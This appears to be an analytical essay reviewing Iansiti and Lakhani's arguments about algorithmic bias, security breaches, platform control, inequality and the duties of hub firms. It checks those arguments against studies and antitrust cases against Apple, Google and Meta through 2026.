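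Iansiti and Lakhani's example of labeling bias comes from research at their own Harvard laboratory, which found that experts reading dental X-rays missed about half of the disease. *Development of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Periapical Disease Detection* (Endres, Hillen and colleagues, 2020), which Lakhani co-wrote, appears to be the published version. Twenty-four surgeons read X-rays of 102 patients whose teeth another surgeon had also tested physically, and on average they missed 49 percent of the lesions. The researchers then trained a model on 2,902 X-rays that four surgeons had labeled by eye, and it also missed 49 percent. The book says that data labeled this way amplify the experts' mistakes, but this model missed no more than the surgeons did on average.

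A model can enlarge a bias, however. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained software to recognize who was doing what in a photograph. About two thirds of the people cooking in the training pictures were women, but the software identified about 84 percent of the cooks in its output as women. The gap between women and men grew from just over 33 percentage points to 68.

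Ordinary guessing can produce a jump of that size. Suppose that 100 pictures show 67 women and 33 men cooking, and that half the pictures of each gender are too unclear to tell. A model that gets the clear pictures right and guesses the more likely gender for the rest will label the cook in every unclear picture a woman. It will label all 67 women and about 17 of the men as women, for a total of 84.

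The increase arose when the model made its predictions, although Iansiti and Lakhani attributed it to the tagging of the photographs. Zhao and colleagues required the overall proportions in the model's predictions to stay near those in the training data. This method reduced the amplification by 47.5 percent in one task and 40.5 percent in another, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it cannot correct an imbalance in the training data.

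Iansiti and Lakhani advise managers to choose a model that suits carefully chosen objectives and to train it on data that represent the problem and come from a transparent source. More varied faces would probably have helped the face-analysis software. The X-ray labels were wrong, which more varied data would not have fixed, and for that problem they say one needs an objective measure of the outcome, such as the physical test of each tooth.

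They also regard some bias as "virtually unavoidable", because no data set covers every situation, labels simplify what they describe, and every algorithm has a purpose that favors some results. The last reason uses "bias" more loosely than usual. A social network that ranks posts by engagement instead of accuracy has chosen its goal, and better data cannot correct that choice.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a newer form of the hiring problem in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had language models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash screen job applicants. Telling a model not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests, but it failed once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black candidates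 over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what happened with Amazon's tool. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

### Security and privacy

The Equifax breach of 2017 began with a flaw the company could have fixed. A US government cybersecurity center had warned that a weakness in Apache Struts, a free program for building business websites, let outsiders run commands on a company's machines. Two days later, attackers searching the internet for vulnerable sites found one at Equifax. Inside, they found a database of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to search more than 50 other databases. They disguised their searches as normal traffic and went undetected for 76 days. The breach exposed the names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and other details of 147.9 million people, nearly half the US population. Equifax discovered it in late July and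 told the public in September.

The loss was enormous because one set of passwords gave access to so many records. But Iansiti and Lakhani blame antiquated systems and poor management, so the case is more an example of an old company that gathered data without learning to protect them than of the dangers of digital operating models. In February 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. Officials said then that they had seen no sign of anyone using the data, which suggests espionage more than fraud.

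Iansiti and Lakhani use the word "hijacking" for a different kind of attack, in which someone uses a digital system much as its designers intended but to do harm. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. About 200 people watched it live, and apparently none of them reported it. Facebook removed the video after the police called, when it had about 4,000 views, but other users were already spreading copies. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first day and blocked 1.2 million of those during upload, which means about 300,000 got onto the site. Some users got past its filters by recutting the video, changing the sound or adding a watermark.

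Faster detection solves only part of this problem. When another gunman streamed an attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch cut the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on another site drew more than three million views. This supports Iansiti and Lakhani's warning in chapter 9 that even the hub that first carried a message may be unable to stop it.

### Platform control

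Facebook grew partly by letting outside developers build apps on its network, and within five years it had more than nine million apps. Until Facebook changed its rules in 2014, an app could collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, paid people to take a survey and install such an app. About 270,000 people installed it, exposing the data of more than 50 million people, or about 185 for each installation. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in breach of Facebook's terms. Facebook told the consultancy to delete the data in 2015 but did not audit it. In 2018 Facebook raised its estimate to as many as 87 million people, a figure the book leaves out.

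Iansiti and Lakhani conclude that the openness that lets outsiders invent things on a platform also makes it dangerous, because people can misuse it without breaking in. They compare Apple, which approves each app in advance, with Google, whose more open store had distributed many more malicious apps. Stricter control, however, brings a company close to being a censor, because it decides what may appear on its platform.

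The book's account of the political effects is weaker. Iansiti and Lakhani wrote that there was evidence Cambridge Analytica had used similar tactics to help the Brexit campaign. In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported after a long investigation that the firm had not been involved in the referendum campaign, beyond some early inquiries about data held by the UK Independence Party. Cambridge Analytica did improperly obtain Facebook data, but that does not show that the data changed many votes.

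The book's account of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts around the 2016 American election, has a similar problem. Iansiti and Lakhani wrote that the agency seemed to have been especially effective in suppressing the African American vote in key states. They said it reached 126 million Facebook users, but that was Facebook's estimate of how many people might have seen at least one of its posts over more than two years. The US Senate Intelligence Committee confirmed in 2019 that the agency had targeted Black Americans more than any other group, which is evidence of its intent but doesn't show that it succeeded in suppressing their vote.

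In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with what they could have seen on Twitter. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was mostly among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They did not cover Facebook or Instagram, where much of the material aimed at Black Americans appeared, so the claim about suppressed votes is unproven but not refuted.

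### Inequality

The book's fifth category starts with inequality between firms. A hub firm can set terms for its complementors, as Apple does with its app fee, and can also compete with them. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied such competition in *Competing with complementors* (2018), following more than 150,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon in 22 subcategories. Ten months later, Amazon was selling about 3 percent of these products itself, and it tended to choose popular ones with good reviews. Small sellers who faced this competition then seemed less inclined to expand on the site. Shoppers benefited, because shipping became cheaper and more people bought the products. A seller on such a platform might reasonably fear that success will attract competition from the platform's owner, even though Amazon rarely entered in this way over those ten months.

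In chapter 9 Iansiti and Lakhani extend the argument to society as a whole and predict that concentration and inequality will probably get worse. They point to the growing power of hubs, to software that takes over many tasks, and to general data and algorithm skills that displace knowledge of a particular industry. They expect gaps to widen between workers, companies and regions, and to widen faster than in the Industrial Revolution because digital technology is changing every industry at about the same time.

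Iansiti and Lakhani compare the likely reaction to that of the Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines near Nottingham in 1811. Some workers had first asked for a share of the factories' profits, a tax on cloth to support the unemployed, or a slower introduction of machinery, but the mill owners refused. The government eventually sent more than 14,000 soldiers. Two dozen Luddites were hanged and 51 were transported to Australia. Iansiti and Lakhani conclude that leaders should deal with such grievances early.

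The comparison fits better than Iansiti and Lakhani's account of the history suggests. The knitting frames around Nottingham were hand-operated and their basic design was two centuries old, whereas Iansiti and Lakhani describe coal-powered machinery replacing people who worked at home. Many knitters rented their frames from the merchants who bought their work. They objected to low pay, high rents and the use of untrained labor to make shoddy goods. A seller on Amazon is in a similar position, since the seller depends on equipment that a more powerful firm owns and objects mainly to the terms.

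So far the prediction has been more accurate about companies than about workers. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up a little under a quarter of its value at the end of 2019 and nearly 40 percent by late 2025. The 2025 group included all five American hub firms that Iansiti and Lakhani had named in 2017, although the most valuable company, Nvidia, is a chipmaker. But David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that for a time after the pandemic, pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid Americans, which reversed a sizable part of the increase in wage inequality since 1980. They attributed this to stronger competition among employers for workers, which would not last if AI reduced the demand for labor as much as chapter 9 suggests.

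## The duties of hub firms, regulators and communities

Iansiti and Lakhani expect hub firms to do more than obey the law. At the end of the 2017 article, they called these firms "de facto stewards" of the economy's long-term health. They asked hubs to build value sharing into their business models, so that complementors can keep growing, and to support the wider industries around them. They did not say how large a share is fair, and they left that question open when they raised it in chapter 8 of their 2020 book, so their principle doesn't determine whether Apple's 30 percent fee on purchases inside iPhone apps is too high.

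Iansiti and Lakhani ask more of hub firms in the book than they did in the article. In 2017 they wrote that responsibility for sustaining the digital economy rests "partly" with the leaders of hub firms, and in 2020 they wrote that it rests "in large part" with them. The duty also covers more people in the book. In chapter 8 they count Google's work on removing bias from its algorithms and Facebook's removal of harmful videos as examples of a keystone strategy, a hub's policy of keeping the network around it healthy. In chapter 10 they add a duty to cooperate, arguing that Facebook, Google and Twitter would all gain from a common approach to truth and bias. Self-interest is a weaker reason for this duty than for the others, because a company that pays to clean up a shared problem also benefits rivals that did nothing.

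### The argument from self-interest

The case for stewardship rests on three premises:

1. A hub firm earns its money from a network of users and complementors.
2. If the firm harms them, they leave or contribute less.
3. In the long run, the firm loses more this way than it gained by the harm.

So leaders who want the firm to last will do what ethics requires anyway. In Chapter 8, Iansiti and Lakhani call looking after the network "the only way to preserve a networked business for the long term". Iansiti put it more strongly in a February 2020 LinkedIn essay, *AI is inadvertently fueling the ability to cause harm*, which Keystone later reposted. He wrote that a firm that harms its communities will fail because users abandon it, competitors attack, partners escape and governments step in.

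The second premise is doubtful where users have nowhere else to go. Suppose a hub earns $10 a month from each user, and more intrusive tracking would raise that to $11. The tracking raises total revenue as long as fewer than about 9 percent of users leave, however much the others dislike it. Network effects make leaving harder, since nobody wants to be the first to move to an empty network. If enough users do leave, the same effects speed up the hub's decline, so losing users is a real threat to the hub, but it may come very late.

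The article's examples come from markets where people had alternatives. Uber improved its treatment of drivers while competitors were offering them the chance to earn more, and companies could choose Linux over Microsoft for cloud computing. Facebook's users had fewer alternatives, and their number grew from 2.13 billion to 2.32 billion in 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Iansiti's essay also names Equifax as a firm that depends on the trust of its communities. But most of the people whose records Equifax lost were not its customers and could not take their data elsewhere. Equifax's revenue rose from about $3.4 billion in 2017 to about $5.7 billion in 2024. The main penalty came from governments and courts, in a settlement of up to $700 million.

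Economists make a version of the same argument. If a good app is worth an extra dollar to each user, the platform's owner can charge a dollar more for access, so it gains by letting good apps flourish. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reviewed this theory in an appendix to *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) and listed cases where it fails. A platform funded by advertising may earn more by steering people to its own services than it loses by making the platform worse. A platform can also hide what it does. Khan observed that if Apple delayed Spotify's updates, listeners might blame Spotify.

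The remaining threat on Iansiti's list is government action. It can penalize neglect even when nobody can leave, but only if regulators are able and willing to act. The argument from self-interest therefore depends on strong regulation in the markets where a hub controls a competitive bottleneck.

### A legal duty to users

Chapter 8 links the keystone idea to a proposal that would turn part of this duty into law. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), the law professors Jack Balkin of Yale and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard asked why Google and Facebook may use personal information for their own ends when doctors and lawyers may not. They proposed that such companies become information fiduciaries, with a legal duty not to use people's data against them. The companies would guarantee security and privacy, disclose breaches, and pass data only to firms that accepted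 similar rules. In return, the federal government would override many state and local laws. Balkin explained in *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016) that the government would offer companies incentives to accept this status rather than simply impose it.

Iansiti and Lakhani treat keystone strategy and the fiduciary duty as closely related, but the two ideas start from opposite views of the business. A keystone strategy assumes that a hub does well by treating its users well. Balkin, by contrast, wrote in *How to Fix Social Media* (2018) that digital capitalism creates "perverse incentives" for social media companies and encourages surveillance. The fiduciary duty also protects a narrower group, the people whose data a company holds. It does not help an app developer or merchant who thinks the hub takes too much.

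The best-known criticism of the information fiduciary proposal is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Doctors need private facts to treat a patient, whereas Facebook collects them as a condition of using a communications network. Khan and Pozen argued that the company has little economic reason to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers. They traced many of the harms to Facebook's business model and market dominance, which the proposal would leave in place, and feared that it would distract lawmakers from stronger measures. The Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies* gives some support to that fear, reporting that Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse the idea in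 an interview.

The objection about shareholders is the weaker of the two. Tuch (2020) pointed out in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that Delaware, where Facebook was incorporated, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. A director who deliberately breaks a legal duty to users therefore also breaches the duty to shareholders, even if the breach makes money. Tuch found no sign that courts had encountered the supposed conflict in financial services, where similar duties exist. He conceded that supporters of the model still need to specify what the duties require. Until they do, nobody can tell whether the model would end advertising based on personal data or only curb the worst uses of it.

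Balkin largely agreed with his critics on market power. In his reply, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he describes the duties as confidentiality, care and loyalty, and says they must "run with the data" to anyone who receives it. He held that the model is compatible with duties to shareholders but is no substitute for antitrust law. He also proposed that platforms meet two conditions in exchange for their legal immunity for what users post. They would have to let other companies' applications work with theirs, provided those companies accepted the same duties, and let regulators inspect their algorithms. With these additions, Balkin answers much of the complaint about market power. The complaint applies more strongly to Iansiti and Lakhani, because they adopted the 2016 version while rejecting breakups.

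### What a breakup would separate

Iansiti and Lakhani argue against breakups in only a few sentences of chapter 8. If a government split a winner-take-all business, they wrote, one of the pieces "would simply emerge as the winner", and the problem would return. This is plausible if the pieces offer the same service. Suppose a court divided Facebook's users at random between two new networks. People would want to rejoin their friends, and the network that got ahead would probably attract the rest.

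Most proposals divide companies along other lines. Khan wants to bar dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them, or at least make them do so through separate affiliates. If Amazon had to give up its own products, the marketplace and the product business would not compete for the same users, so neither could take over the other's market. The marketplace would stay dominant but would have less reason to copy a merchant's bestseller or favor its own version. American law has imposed such separations on railroads, banks and television networks.

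The 1984 breakup of AT&T supports Iansiti and Lakhani's point that a breakup may not last, but it also opened the long-distance market for two decades. It separated the local telephone monopolies from long-distance service, where rivals already existed, and AT&T's share of long-distance calling fell from over 80 percent to a little more than half by 1996. Many of the separated companies later merged again, and one of the former local companies bought AT&T in 2005.

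Undoing a merger is also different from splitting a single network. Instagram and WhatsApp had their own users before Facebook bought them in 2012 and 2014, and would keep those users after a sale. Many people use several social apps, so the three could plausibly coexist.

Interoperability, which requires competing services to work together, directly addresses the network effects that Iansiti and Lakhani describe. If a user of a small messaging app can write to anyone on WhatsApp, the small app no longer needs a billion users of its own. Data portability, the right to move one's data to another service, does much less by itself. The 2017 article mentions proposals to copy the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change companies. That rule works because phone networks already connect to one another. Someone who moves their photos from Facebook to a new social network still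 can't use it to reach friends who stayed on Facebook.

Separation also has drawbacks. Shoppers could lose benefits such as the cheaper shipping that Zhu and Liu found when Amazon sold products itself. Khan accepted that each case needs study and that few may justify separation. More competition can also make privacy worse. According to *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a publisher that gives up advertising based on personal data earns about 70 percent less, so a company that respects its users' privacy is at a competitive disadvantage. This supports Iansiti and Lakhani's doubts about breakups, although it is a better argument for strong privacy law than for trusting hub leaders.

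Robert Atkinson and Aurelien Portuese defend large platforms more broadly in *Platforms Are the New Organizational Paradigm* (2023), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include several large technology companies. They regard concentration as a benefit where network effects are strong, because people gain from being on the same network, and they want antitrust authorities to judge firms by their conduct and ignore their size. They warn that earlier remedies helped foreign competitors. Under government pressure, AT&T licensed the transistor to 35 companies in 1952 and later to Sony, which then took market share from American manufacturers. But Atkinson and Portuese acknowledge that the licenses also helped Texas Instruments and a predecessor of Intel. Their history supports an argument about national advantage better than one about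 harm to innovation. It also does not answer Khan's point that some conduct is hard to police while the conflict of interest remains.

### Regulators and communities

In Chapter 10, Iansiti and Lakhani ask governments to set up lasting collaborative structures with regulatory power and continuing help from experts. They argue that privacy and bias are hard to define and keep changing, and that officials cannot fully understand the systems they oversee. They doubt that fines are the best remedy. They do not say who would choose the experts or what happens when a company refuses to cooperate, and an agency that learns about an industry mostly from its largest firms may adopt those firms' views. *Platform Regulation* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, describes a similar proposal for a dedicated digital authority that would enforce portability and interoperability.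 It also reports research suggesting that self-regulation is most useful when companies face a credible threat of government action.

Iansiti and Lakhani worried that the GDPR, the European privacy law that took effect in 2018, would favor large companies because they could best afford to comply. There is evidence for this in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, in which Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google's and Facebook's, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. These changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in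 Google's store disappeared after the law and that new arrivals fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have abused personal data. INET makes a similar complaint about American state privacy laws. These laws treat data a company collects itself more leniently than data it gets from others, which benefits a hub with many services of its own, and INET recommends ending the difference.

Iansiti and Lakhani also want communities to act as a check on hub firms. They propose new organizations, modeled on Linux and Wikipedia but with a broader and more powerful mandate, that would watch for problems such as false news and algorithmic bias and respond quickly. They cite research by Shane Greenstein, Grace Gu and Feng Zhu, who found that political bias in Wikipedia articles tends to fade as more people edit them, and that editors also become less biased.

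The comparison leaves out that those communities get their power from controlling what they produce. Wikipedia's editors can change its pages and Linux's maintainers decide what enters the code, but volunteers watching Facebook have no such control. The Equifax breach illustrates the problem, since the open-source community behind Apache Struts had published a fix that Equifax failed to install.

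Community Notes, on X, comes closer to the proposal. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that reposts fell by about 46 percent after a post received a note. But Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found no significant overall drop in engagement with misleading posts, probably because notes arrived after the posts had done most of their spreading. X also owns the system and can change its rules at any time, so the volunteers have no independent mandate.

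### The record to December 2026

In chapter 10, Iansiti and Lakhani doubted that any hub firm would again fight antitrust authorities as openly as Microsoft did in the 1990s. Their forecast now looks wrong. In April 2025, US judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had willfully violated her order to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying, and she referred the matter to prosecutors. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but said Apple could charge some commission on those sales.

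Spotify's complaint against Apple, which chapter 8 uses as an example of platform control, took five years to produce a decision. In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for forbidding music apps to tell iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The Commission's usual method would have produced a fine of about €40 million, and it added the rest as a deterrent. The decision, which Apple appealed, did not condemn the 30 percent fee itself, so it left open how large a fee would be fair.

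Cases like this one persuaded European lawmakers to set rules in advance. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024, bars them from favoring their own services in rankings and from using merchants' private data to compete with those merchants. It also requires data portability and some interoperability between messaging services. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million over its limits on developers and Meta, Facebook's parent, €200 million for making Europeans choose between paying and accepting personalized advertising. Both companies appealed.

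Apple takes in €500 million in about half a day, which supports Iansiti and Lakhani's doubts about fines. The orders that came with the fines, backed by the threat of further penalties, seem to have had more effect. Apple rewrote its terms for developers, and Meta agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalized advertising from January 2026. The DMA's portability rule resembles an idea mentioned in the 2017 article, but the rule is compulsory, whereas Iansiti and Lakhani hoped companies would cooperate. The DMA's interoperability rule has been slow to take effect. WhatsApp opened to two small European messaging apps in late 2025, while Signal declined to connect because it feared for its users' privacy.

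The American case over Google's search engine led to something closer to the book's proposals. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and the government asked him to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' searches with qualified competitors. A standing technical committee of outside experts, with legal power behind it, helps to oversee the order. This is much as chapter 10 recommends, though the committee came from a lawsuit that Google fought throughout. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed soon afterward.

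The data-sharing order also resembles a remedy in *Regulating the Feedback Effect* (2020), a chapter in a volume edited by Kevin Werbach. The chapter argues that ordinary antitrust remedies do not restore competition, because user data keep improving a dominant firm's algorithms, and that such firms should have to share data with rivals. Iansiti and Lakhani's objection to breakups has little force against this remedy, because sharing data gives competitors part of the advantage that would otherwise let one firm win again.

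In *FTC v. Meta*, the FTC sought to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not shown that the company still held a monopoly. He found that TikTok and YouTube now compete with Facebook and Instagram for people's time. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling suggests that users have more choice than the bottleneck theory implies, at least for watching videos. Boasberg did not decide whether a breakup would work, so the case doesn't test the claim that one fragment of a divided company would come to dominate.

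Regulators have used both cooperation and compulsion with AI companies. In 2025, independent experts drafted a code of practice under the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act itself. Italy's competition authority used compulsion in December 2025, when it ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. Meta was offering its own assistant there, so the case involved the conflict of interest that Khan had described. The authority acted before the terms could drive competitors out.
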